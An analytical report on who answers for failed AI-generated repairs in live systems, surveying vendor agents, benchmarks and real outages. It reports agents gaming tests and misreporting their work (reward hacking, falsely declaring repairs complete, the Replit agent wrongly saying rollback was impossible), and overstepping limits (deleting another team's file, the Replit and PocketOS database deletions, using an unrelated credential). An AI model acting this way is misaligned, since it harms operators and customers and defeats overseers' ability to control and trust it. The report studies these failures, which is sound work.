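# Accountability and liability when AI-generated fixes fail in regulated and high-reliability operations

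## How an AI-generated fix reaches a live system, and who is involved

An AI-generated fix is a repair to a live system that an AI proposed, wrote or carried out. These systems handle card payments, cloud computing, hospital records, electricity and other services that people expect to work at any hour. When one failed, engineers on duty used to do nearly all the work of reading the alarms, finding what had broken and typing the commands to repair it. Large language models now do part of that job. Microsoft and Amazon sell tools that investigate a failing service and offer to repair it, and Google has built its own for the services it runs. Sometimes the repair makes the failure worse. Someone then has to explain what happened, and a different person or company may have to pay for the damage.

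### From alert to incident review

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI in service operations, define a fault as a condition that can produce incorrect behaviour, and a failure as a departure of the delivered service from its specification. An incident is a period in which the service misses an operational target or credibly threatens to. They divide incident handling into six stages: detecting the incident, triage (grouping the alerts and finding an owner), localising the problem, diagnosing it, mitigating it and learning from it. Approval, deployment and checking fall within mitigation, the stage at which a fix first changes the live system.

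AI enters well before that. At Google, a system called Detectr sorts through support tickets, forum posts and social media for clusters of complaints that suggest an outage. When an ordinary alarm fires, another system, AI Alert, intercepts it and spends about two minutes attaching recent changes, related anomalies and similar past incidents. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, Google's white paper on the subject, describe AI Alert as read-only, meaning that it can inspect the live system but cannot alter it. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, Google's name for running large services with the methods of software engineering.)

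A read-only system can still do much of the work of diagnosing a failure. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), by a developer on the team behind Amazon's coding product Kiro, describes one example. The team uses an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses its own next steps and calls other software to carry them out. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm fired because responses from an AI model were stalling halfway. Within 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the agent had posted a diagnosis that narrowed the cause to a software bug or a capacity problem, along with a recommended next action. The engineer on call read it and replied in one sentence. This is the team's own showcase, so the agent probably performed better than it usually does.

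The AI agent then proposes a fix. In an example for its Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft describes a hypothetical alert at 3:47 a.m. Memory use on a server has climbed to 94% over two hours, nobody has deployed new code, and a restart fixed a similar problem in January. The agent recommends a restart and displays two buttons, Approve and Deny. The engineer approves, the agent restarts the service, memory use drops to 42%, and the agent marks the incident as resolved.

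An example from Zhao and colleagues shows why a fix that seems to work may not have removed the fault. A new release of a payment service stores data in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills up, the program keeps pausing to reclaim it, and payment calls slow down. The checkout software then resends the slow calls, which adds traffic to a service that is already overloaded. A restart may shorten the delays for a while, but the fault remains, and a memory reading taken minutes later can't show whether memory will fill up again. Rolling back the release, which returns the system to its state before the change, removes the fault. Even then, recovery is complete only when the service is meeting its target again and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable state.

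A setting determines whether anyone approves the fix. In review mode, Microsoft's agent asks for approval before it changes the operator's cloud infrastructure. In autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends review mode for incidents in live systems. The agent as a whole starts in review mode, but an incident response plan, the set of instructions for handling a given kind of alert, starts in autonomous mode unless the operator changes it. Microsoft also advises operators to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then let it act alone on the patterns that people consistently approve.

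At Google, an agent called AI Operator acts alone on minor incidents but needs an engineer's consent for critical operations. It never executes its own plan. A separate control program, Actus, first performs a dry run, which predicts the action's effect without changing anything. Actus also confirms that the action concerns an open incident and checks for other changes already under way. If the risk looks high, it withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and sends the decision to a person. Engineers can pause every AI action in progress with a "Red Button". This amounts to a fast, largely automated form of change control, the procedure by which an organisation proposes, tests, approves, records and reverses changes to a live system.

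After acting, AI Operator waits for a set period. If the alert has cleared, it stops; otherwise, it investigates again and forms a new plan. The last step is the incident review, which establishes what happened and what should change. Google's tools reconstruct the sequence of events for the review from chat messages, notes and typed commands. *AI in SRE*, a shorter account of the same programme by Malesevic and Heiser, adds that agents write the first draft of the review. One family of tools may therefore propose a fix, apply it, decide whether it worked and draft the report on it.

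### Four forms of fix

The AI has the least autonomy when it only gives advice and a person carries it out. For example, Google's Incident Hypothesis tool gives the on-call engineer one likely cause and steps to verify it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues compared incidents with and without this help and found that it cut the average time to mitigation by 10%.

A code patch changes the program and normally goes through code review and a release process. In a white paper, Google's engineers say they expect to rely more on AI-written patches during incidents. As AI speeds up programming, dozens of changes may follow the one that caused the problem, and rolling back to the last good version would also remove the security patches and bug fixes among them. Adding a new patch avoids this. They also warn that line-by-line review cannot keep up with four to ten times as much code and ends in rubber-stamping,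 so they want reviewers to look at designs and policies instead. It is unclear what design an engineer would review for a patch that an AI wrote during an outage.

A configuration change alters a program's settings, such as how many requests it accepts per second or how often it retries a failed one, without changing its code. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists higher request limits and more database write capacity among the remedies its Ops Agent may recommend. Such a change can be a single number, which makes it quick to approve, but its effect can be very large.

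In the fourth form, the AI acts on the system itself by restarting a service, redirecting traffic or adding machines. The big suppliers have only recently begun to offer this. AWS's *Document history* dates its first page on such "directed actions" to 25 August 2026, and its pages on staged plans that can be rolled back to 2 December. A person must approve each operation. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* describes a test of the August version by the consultancy Classmethod. The agent asked for consent before every change, and the system blocked a firewall change that was not on its list of supported actions. Microsoft's agent likewise cannot delete anything or run commands on the store that holds passwords and keys.

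One fix can combine several forms, and not all of them can be undone. An engineer can restore an old setting or an old version of the code, but cannot undo a restart, because it discards whatever the program was holding in memory.

Suppliers and researchers also grade these tools by how much they may do alone, but their scales differ. At Google, level 3 means that the AI acts without approval in well-defined situations, while on the scale Zhao and colleagues use, it means that a person has explicitly approved the action. Their audit of 22 systems from the research literature found 14 that only advise, six that investigate with read-only access and two that can change anything. The evidence for those two included no controlled comparison in live operation. Their search ended in August 2026, the same month AWS documented its directed actions, so commercial products have moved ahead of the published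 evidence.

Some practitioners think AI tools should not be able to change systems during incidents. Beth Adele Long of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs argued for read-only access in a question session that Salter (2026) wrote up in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*. Long argued that any power to change the system that is strong enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous, and that responders already have enough to work out.

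### The parties, and an invented case

Suppose a bank pays a payments processor $200,000 a month for a service that the processor promises will be available 99.95% of each month. One day payments slow down. The processor's AI tool suggests restarting the database and letting the software retry failed requests more times. The engineer on call approves both changes after 90 seconds, and the tool applies them. The retries overload the database, payments stop for five hours, and the bank loses $3 million.

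In a 30-day month, 99.95% availability allows 21.6 minutes of downtime. Five hours is almost 14 times that and lowers the month's availability to about 99.3%. The bank's loss equals 15 months of fees.

Each payment can generate one initial request plus one for every retry allowed, so raising the limit from one retry to three doubles the maximum from two requests per payment to four. Retrying is sensible when failures are brief and unrelated to one another. When requests fail because the database is already too busy, however, retries add to the load and cause more failures. An engineer in a hurry would see both halves of the proposal as routine fixes.

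The processor in this case is the *operator*, the organisation that runs the service and applies the fix. The engineer is the *approver*, the person who authorises a fix before it reaches the live system. The bank is the *customer*. An *AI supplier* built the tool on a model trained by another company, the *model developer*. A *regulator*, a public authority with power over the bank, the processor or both, will want to know what went wrong. The failed payments also harmed shoppers and merchants, who had no say in these arrangements.

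The AI supplier and the model developer are often different companies. Azure SRE Agent uses Anthropic's models by default in most commercial regions, and Azure OpenAI by default in the European Union and the United Kingdom. Anthropic is a subprocessor, a company that handles data on Microsoft's behalf, and Microsoft applies its own product terms to customers who use Anthropic's models. An operator with offices on two continents could therefore get fixes from two developers' models through one product. The Kiro team puts its hardest questions to models from three providers at once. Google, by contrast, trains the model, builds the tool and runs the service.

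### Regulated and high-reliability operations

In this report, an operation is regulated if a public authority sets binding conditions on how it runs, can inspect it and can penalise breaches. Banks, grid companies and hospitals are typical examples.

"High-reliability" is a researchers' term and has no legal force. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, traces it to a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that began work in the mid-1980s and studied US Navy aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The group asked how organisations with many opportunities for disaster had mostly avoided it. Gene Rochlin, one of the founders, later listed six marks of such an organisation. It must stay reliable to be allowed to operate, and perform well enough to satisfy the public. It cannot easily give up a little safety for a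 little more capacity. It avoids learning its main task by trial and error, because the first error may leave no chance of another trial. It has to manage complex technology in real time, and outsiders notice almost at once when its service or safety slips. Roberts concedes that the field has never agreed on a definition and that researchers tend to start from organisations they already believe to be reliable.

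The payments processor meets most of Rochlin's criteria. Its promise of 99.95% availability allows 21.6 minutes of failure a month, which would be unacceptable for a reactor. The criterion about trial and error is difficult for AI-generated fixes, because an agent that applies a remedy, waits and then tries another is learning by trial and error on the live system. That may be reasonable when a wrong guess causes only the 30 to 60 seconds of downtime given for a restart in Microsoft's example, but it is a poor method when the first wrong guess can cause serious harm.

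The Berkeley researchers also found that in emergencies, decisions moved to whoever had the most expertise, regardless of rank. Microsoft's agent accepts approval only from people with its administrator role, so an operator has to make sure those people also understand the failing system.

### Causal responsibility, blame, accountability and liability

After a failed fix, people tend to ask who was responsible, and the question can mean at least four things.

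*Causal responsibility* means only that something contributed to the outcome. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives the example of a guest who breaks a valuable vase because a running child knocks him into it. His movement helped to break the vase, but he is not to blame. In the payments case, the causes were whatever first slowed the service, the model's output, the tool that turned it into a proposal, the engineer's approval, and a database that had no defence against a flood of retries.

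*Blame* requires fault as well. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg in treating a person as blameworthy if their faulty action caused the harm. On this view the AI tool can be a cause of the outage but can't be blamed for it, because it is not a moral agent. They revisit four obstacles to accountability that one of them, Helen Nissenbaum, described in 1996. First, people shift blame to the computer. Second, they treat bugs as nobody's fault. Third, software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them. Fourth, when many people contribute to a result, no single contribution stands out, and the payments case involves at least three companies.

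*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision and face the consequences, whether or not any money is owed. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the political scientist Mark Bovens, gives the standard account, which defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a superior or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is just providing information. He also argues that transparency is not enough, since a forum may never examine what is published. Microsoft's agent records each action, with the exact operation, the time, the diagnosis behind it and the result. That record can help explain an action, but accountability begins when somebody with the standing to demand an explanation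 does so.

A person can owe an explanation without being at fault. If a driver damages a parked car, its owner may fairly ask how it happened before blaming anyone, and the driver may answer that a child ran into the road. The engineer who approved the retries likewise owes an explanation, which may show that the approval was reasonable.

*Liability* is a legal obligation to compensate for harm or pay a penalty. (*Legal and Moral Responsibility* instead uses the word to mean being open to blame or criminal conviction.) Liability need not follow blame. Cooper and colleagues point out that a society may hold someone accountable or liable because of their wealth, position or ability to explain, even if they did not directly cause the harm. The processor could owe the bank money even if each of its employees acted sensibly, and the engineer could be blamed inside the company but owe the bank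 nothing.

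## Why AI-generated fixes fail and what tests show

In the payments case, the AI tool found the right component, an overloaded database, but its remedy took payments down for five hours. A fix can also fail earlier, because the diagnosis is wrong, or later, because nobody checks whether the repair holds. Where the failure began affects who should answer for it. A bad inference suggests a fault in the model or the tool built on it, whereas the operator could usually have corrected an outdated manual or an overly broad permission.

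### How a fix goes wrong

The most obvious cause is a wrong diagnosis. Services call one another, so the component producing the most errors is often failing because of a fault elsewhere. If a database slows down, for example, the checkout service that depends on it may time out thousands of times a minute. An agent that reads the error logs may blame checkout and keep restarting it while the database stays slow. A diagnosis can also be correct but incomplete. Zhao and colleagues cite OpenRCA 2.0, a test of 500 cases in which AI systems named the correct service 76.0% of the time but found the complete set of causes only 20.7% of the time. A fix that addresses only some of the causes may do nothing, or may work until the remaining causes create trouble again.

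An AI agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still choose the wrong fix. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, give the example of a fault in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. An agent may correctly identify the affected service and restart it, but the service still can't find the others it needs. That restart is only useless, but some fixes break healthy systems. In an experiment by Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, a model responded to a memory leak by restarting the leaking service, and the disruption spread through three downstream services.

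Some fixes only hide the symptom. For example, if an alarm fires because 40,000 orders are waiting in a queue, an agent can clear the alarm in seconds by deleting the orders.

Stale documentation is harder to spot, because the agent may follow the written instructions perfectly. AI tools search for remedies in operators' runbooks, which are written procedures for known kinds of incident. Suppose an old runbook says to free disk space by deleting a certain folder of logs, and the operator has since started storing transaction records there. An engineer who remembers the change would stop, but an agent that retrieves the page has no reason to. An outdated internal wiki misled an AI tool at Amazon in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues add that an agent's stored memory of past incidents can go stale, so that one wrong diagnosis becomes supporting evidence for the next. They found no memory system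 that reliably retires old entries.

AI-generated fixes can also fail because an agent has permission to do more than its task requires. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent made a bad choice, but it could delete the file only because its permissions covered the other team's files.

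Finally, a code patch can pass its tests without repairing the fault. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler translates a program into instructions, which a virtual machine then runs. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a list. A wrong number in the compiler made it skip this step in some cases, so the virtual machine treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it should not have accessed.

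mruby's developers corrected the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point where the crash occurred. The crash stopped, and the patch passed the test. However, other routines still had the same weakness, and on some inputs the program now carried on silently with the wrong arguments. In a payment system, that could be worse than the original crash, because a crash at least sets off an alarm.

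### How strong the published evidence is

Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for each system from E0 to E4. E0 is an untested proposal. E1 is a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases, often with faults researchers created deliberately. It allows comparison between systems but provides little evidence about faults that arise naturally. E2 replays real past incidents with the benefit of hindsight. E3 is a deployment or user study, which establishes that people use the system but not that the service improves. Only E4, a planned comparison in live operation that measures both recovery and adverse effects, can establish an outcome.

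The grade applies only to the part of a system that researchers evaluated. If a company has deployed an AI tool's data collector but tested its diagnoses only on old incidents, the diagnoses stay at E2. Twelve of the 22 systems in the audit have E3 evidence, most of it for advice or investigation.

Only two of the audited systems, Nissist and STRATUS, can make changes. Nissist works from troubleshooting guides, carrying out the steps its software supports and leaving the rest to the engineer. The evidence for it is a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, which did not analyse rollback. STRATUS detects and repairs faults by itself and undoes changes that fail. Its guarantee against making things worse holds only if nothing else is changing the system at the same time, every action can be faithfully undone and the risk is bounded. These conditions are hard to meet in a live service,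 where engineers and automated controllers also make changes and a restart can't be undone. So far, STRATUS has only benchmark results (E1).

The survey's only E4 result is for Narya, a system that predates language-model agents. Narya predicts failures and takes preventive actions on virtual machines from a short list. Its developers measured the results in live operation over 15 months, which the short list made feasible. A controlled trial of a more powerful agent would have to let some bad repairs reach real customers, so evidence becomes scarcer as the agent's authority grows.

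Another gap in the audit seems to me more important for approvers. None of the 22 systems was tested at the level where a person approves each action, although Microsoft recommends running its agent that way in live incidents and AWS's agent always works that way. The audited research therefore does not measure how often an approver stops a bad fix.

### GuardedAct: rehearsing the repair first

Cai and colleagues designed GuardedAct, published in September 2026, to catch harmful repairs before they reach the live system. GuardedAct starts with a diagnosis, a map of which services depend on which, and recent measurements. A language model then proposes a ranked list of actions, limited to five types: restarting a service, draining it of traffic, shifting traffic elsewhere, limiting the request rate, and rolling back a configuration.

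GuardedAct tries each action in a simplified copy of the system, which replays the last five minutes of measurements and simulates the next 60 seconds. A service counts as degraded while its slowest responses (the 99th percentile) take over 50% longer than before, or while its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. The action's "blast radius", B, adds up the share of time that each service within three steps of the target spends degraded, weighted by its traffic. GuardedAct then calculates a rollback confidence:

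RC = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

B_max is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions in the current incident, and r is a score for how easily that type of action can be undone. For a configuration rollback, r is 0.90, and for a restart it is 0.10. If RC is at least 0.6, the action runs automatically; otherwise, a person reviews it. A restart with half the largest blast radius scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so a person reviews it.

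Under this formula, a configuration rollback can never score below 0.90, so at this threshold it always runs without review, no matter how much damage the simulation predicts. B_max comes from the same incident, so the least harmful of several dangerous actions can pass just because the others are worse.

The researchers tested it on a demonstration social network, injecting each of five kinds of fault 100 times. They compared it with a hand-written runbook, a model acting directly, and the same model limited to the five types of action but without the simulation.

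| Method | Trials recovered | Healthy services degraded | Mean time to recovery | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Hand-written runbook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s | 0% |
| Five action types, no simulation | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35.0% |

A trial counted as recovered if, within five minutes, the system had near-normal response times and under 1% errors on three checks in a row, ten seconds apart. The second column, which measures side effects, is the strongest part of the study. A model acting directly degraded about a quarter of the services that had been working. The runbook was not much safer, so some of this harm comes from applying a standard remedy without checking the circumstances, whether a person or a model chose it. Just restricting the model to five types of action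 removed almost half of the side effects.

The recovery figure is harder to interpret because GuardedAct sent 35% of its actions to a person, and the paper does not explain who then repaired those cases or how it counted them. At the strictest setting, 80% of actions went to a person and 65% of trials still recovered, so some of the escalated cases presumably count as successes. No human engineers did the same tasks for comparison, and the model was roughly at the level of GPT-4, far behind current ones. The experiment also assumed an accurate diagnosis. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that an action aimed at the wrong service could look safe in the simulation and run automatically.

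### Tests of repair on running systems

Qi and colleagues tested how well language-model systems diagnosed faults and chose repairs in 302 incidents in a demonstration online shop. For each incident, they listed the valid actions and their targets. The strongest systems, which could look up reference material, named the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but chose a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when these systems identified both the service and the type of fault, 39.5% to 62.0% of their repairs were invalid. When the researchers replayed one system's choices on a running copy of the shop, 146 of the 302 were valid and restored the service. The test measured whether repairs suited the fault but not whether they had side effects, and it did not compare the systems with people.

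This result matters to approvers because a convincing and correct explanation of the cause is little evidence that the proposed action is right, and during an incident the explanation is often easier to check than the action.

*Incident-Arena* (October 2026) is the most demanding test of live repair I know of. Fu, Drabla and colleagues point out in it that earlier benchmarks accepted weak proof of success. AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is up afterwards, and ITBench passes it if the alert clears. Google's AI Operator also stops when the alert clears.

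Incident-Arena has 20 tasks in three realistic business applications, and a repair must pass two sets of checks. The first measures speed, errors and completed requests for three minutes under continuing traffic. The second restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, then checks that the repair held, that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what the task allowed. Incident-Arena tested ten combinations of model and agent software over 3,000 trials, and the best combination passed 64.3% of its trials. The comparison included no human engineers.

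A trial could fail in several ways. In 782 of the 1,948 failed trials, the change was in place when the agent reported success but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. In 448, the agent changed a setting it was not permitted to change, most often in a different subsystem from the fault. On tasks with several faults, the agent applied only part of the reference repair in 595 trials and declared the work complete in 549 of them.

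Agents also often failed after making the correct repair. Of the 1,638 trials in which they carried out every step of the reference solution, 41% failed. In about half of those failures, the agent stopped while the service was still impaired, sometimes by backlogs or duplicate records that the original fault had left behind. In most of the others, the agent made a further change that broke a safety rule, such as raising a connection limit past its ceiling after setting it correctly. More computation helped only slightly. The pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest reasoning setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost per trial rose 2.3 times.

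The clearest comparison with humans comes from DBA-Bench, a set of 106 database tasks that Fu and colleagues cite. Human database administrators repaired 93.4% of the scenarios safely, against 17.9% for the best automated system. These results date from mid-2026, and current models have probably narrowed the gap. *DiagDBench* (2026), a newer test that draws partly on real diagnosis records from companies, still reports "persistent performance limitations" in several database agents.

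### Tests of security patches

Security patches are a useful test of AI-written code because the fault comes with an input that makes the program crash. Many benchmarks count a patch as successful if that input no longer causes a crash. Shen and colleagues applied stricter checks to 11 agents on 213 tasks in C and C++. The top three agents stopped the original crash in over 97% of tasks. When the researchers added other inputs that exploit the same fault, the pass rate fell to between 75% and 82%. When they also checked that the program still behaved correctly on harmless inputs, it fell to about half.

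The last check, which measures side effects, lowered the agents' scores the most. Because of side effects, a patch can look excellent in a security report and still break a feature that customers use. The study gives no score for human programmers, but when the researchers audited developers' own security patches to find reference answers, they found that some had not removed the underlying fault.

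*P2Patch* (Tayebi, 2026) used a second agent to attack each new patch. In 41% of runs on 101 real vulnerabilities, this agent found another way to exploit the same flaw after the patch had blocked the first. When the patching agent received those attacks as feedback, it scored 84.7% on tests it had not seen, compared with 78.1% for one attempt by Anthropic's Claude Code. An operator could use the same method, but somebody would still have to check that the patched program does its job, because the attacking agent checks only security.

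AI agents often fail to fix a security flaw and keep the software working at the same time. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined flaws in applications that contain language models, and on average 72.3% of the AI-written patches passed only the security tests or only the functional tests. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) lists ways to pass a narrow test, including switching off the affected feature or writing a special case for the test input. It argues that such a patch is worse than no patch when it breaks part of the feature, because people believe the problem is solved. I think that is right for a flaw that an operator would otherwise keep watching, but it is less clear when the patch at least blocks an attack already under way.

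### How often agents cheat

Some of these patches may have failed because the agent tried to do the task and did it badly. Researchers use "reward hacking" for cases in which an agent passes the check but violates the purpose of the task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this in ordinary tasks. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, these cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. The deleted 9,100 MB file was one example.

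OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test, gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Small differences among the lowest rates deserve less weight, since a rate of 0.8% probably rests on very few runs.

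The same model can also behave very differently in another setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. An operator that runs several agents on a shared incident record could unintentionally create these conditions.

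Cheating is difficult to measure. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants shortcuts in tasks so that software can detect their use. NIST, the US standards agency, identified a different problem in a popular coding benchmark. Its tasks are real bugs that programmers have since fixed, so an agent with internet access can look up the answer. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. An incident review therefore should not rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

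### What an operator can learn from these rates

An operator whose agent applies 200 fixes a month can't use Gray Swan's 0.8% rate to predict one or two cheats a month, even if the agent uses the model that Gray Swan tested. The 0.8% is an average over 25 scenarios, and the operator's work may resemble the worst of them or none. The tool also adds its own instructions, permissions and checks around the model. Fu and colleagues attribute the failure patterns they found to the combination of model and agent software, so an operator that changes either one can't assume the old rate still applies. Microsoft's agent uses different developers' models in different regions, so the rate could differ between an operator's offices.

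The repair benchmarks may understate or overstate how well agents handle real incidents. Fu and colleagues chose tasks that expose weaknesses in leading models, so agents may do better on routine incidents than on these tasks. But Zhao and colleagues note that injected faults differ from the gradual, overlapping failures of real services, which agents may handle worse. Failure rates also don't measure how much harm each failure causes, and an agent that fails often but harmlessly may be a better choice than one that fails once a year and deletes the payment records.

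It is also uncertain how well cheating in tests predicts cheating when more is at stake. Cawley (2026) reports the view stated in the paper's title, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Vaid's experiments give this view some support. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. But this is evidence that cheating carries over between tasks, not that it carries over from low stakes to high.

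Reports from ordinary use show that such failures also happen outside laboratories. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, including 622 destructive actions and 237 cases of unauthorised access. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI model sorted them into categories. More importantly, nobody knows how many runs were uneventful, so the reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

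The published figures are still useful for choosing a tool. A model that cheats in half of its test runs is a poor candidate for unattended repairs, and an operator can reasonably ask a supplier why it chose such a model. The figures also suggest checking whether the repair survives a restart, whether healthy services got worse, and whether the agent changed anything outside its task.

An operator has to collect its own evidence to learn its failure rate. Zhao and colleagues recommend replaying past incidents first, then letting the agent investigate live ones without permission to change anything, and only then allowing small, reversible actions. They would also withdraw that permission if the tool or its working conditions changed materially. After such a change, the earlier trial results may no longer apply.

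## Known failures and the dispute over whether AI caused them

Researchers can read every command an agent issued in a benchmark, but after a real outage, often only the company that ran the agent has that record, and sometimes that company also sells the agent. Outsiders have to rely on leaks, press statements and posts by angry customers, which often give different causes.

### AWS, December 2025

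In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, resolve a problem in a live system two months earlier. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment (the machines, software and settings on which a service runs). The outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon employees told the newspaper that engineers had given the tool the same access they had, and that no second person had to approve the change. They also described another outage involving a different Amazon AI tool.

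Amazon replied publicly that "user error", not AI, caused the interruption. It said access controls were misconfigured, specifically a role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. By Amazon's account, the interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Cost Explorer shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon called the report of a second event "entirely false".

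The newspaper's and Amazon's accounts of the December event conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration, and it did not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The two sides mainly disagree about which of several facts should be called the cause. Their accounts of the second event plainly contradict each other. The newspaper relied on unnamed employees and Amazon was defending a product it sells, so neither account is enough to settle the matter.

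Amazon was the operator, the AI supplier and the engineer's employer, so it was accountable mostly to itself. It reviewed the incident and added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Its description of the incident as "user error" still matters to other companies that use Kiro, because the same reasoning would make them responsible if their agents deleted something under the same conditions.

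### Amazon's shopping site, March 2026

Amazon's retail site had several outages within a week in early March 2026. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing note described a trend of incidents with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the contributing factors. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes.

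Business Insider, which also cited internal documents, gave figures for two of the outages. On 2 March, shoppers saw wrong delivery times and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. According to the documents, Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers, was a primary contributor. On 5 March, orders on Amazon's North American sites fell by 99%, a loss of about 6.3 million, after someone released a change without the required documentation and approval. Amazon lost about 2% as many orders in the outage that the documents linked to an AI tool as in the other one.

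Amazon rejected much of this coverage. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as unrelated to AI, because its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

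These denials conflict with only part of the reporting. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice has made an "AI-assisted change" even if the tool wrote no code, so the briefing note and the denial can both be accurate. Business Insider described a 90-day programme of stricter checks, including review by two people, on several hundred critical systems. Those checks cover every change, whether or not the engineer used AI, so they are also consistent with Amazon's account. Only the reported requirement that seniors sign off AI-assisted changes directly contradicts what Amazon said, and Amazon noted that the Financial Times had since corrected some of its first assertions.

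The claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept. Amazon's own word, "inferred", suggests that the tool drew a conclusion the wiki page may not have stated. If the page did give the bad instruction outright, Amazon could plausibly argue that an engineer who read it without the tool would have made the same mistake. But a person who opens an old wiki page can see when it was last edited, and an AI tool's summary may leave that out. Comparing the page with the tool's answer could quickly resolve this, but Amazon has published neither.

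Amazon teams discussed the causes of these outages at a weekly operations meeting. The company then corrected the problem and updated its internal guidance. The public learned that an engineer had followed bad advice, but not who had left the wiki out of date or who had connected the AI tool to it.

### Replit, July 2025, and PocketOS, April 2026

Two smaller companies' failures are better documented, because the people who lost data described them in public while they were happening.

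In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service that hosts software and offers an AI agent to write it. The agent deleted the live database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change without his permission. He posted screenshots showing that the database had held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. In the screenshots, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results, "panicked" and run a database command without permission. If that account is right, the agent deleted the database while trying to repair a fault that did not exist, but a model's later explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted.

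The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. An operator who had believed the agent might have spent days rebuilding data that a rollback could have restored in a few clicks.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion was unacceptable and "should never be possible", offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent working on a program could no longer reach its customers' data. It also started work on a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but cannot change anything. Masad did not call the loss user error, which would have been a poor explanation because Lemkin had told the agent to leave the system alone and Replit's product lacked the separation between databases.

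PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its data in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By his account, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when a password or key failed to match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. To do so, it searched for a credential and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that credential to manage web addresses, but Railway's credentials of that kind gave full control of the account. One command deleted the live database in nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old.

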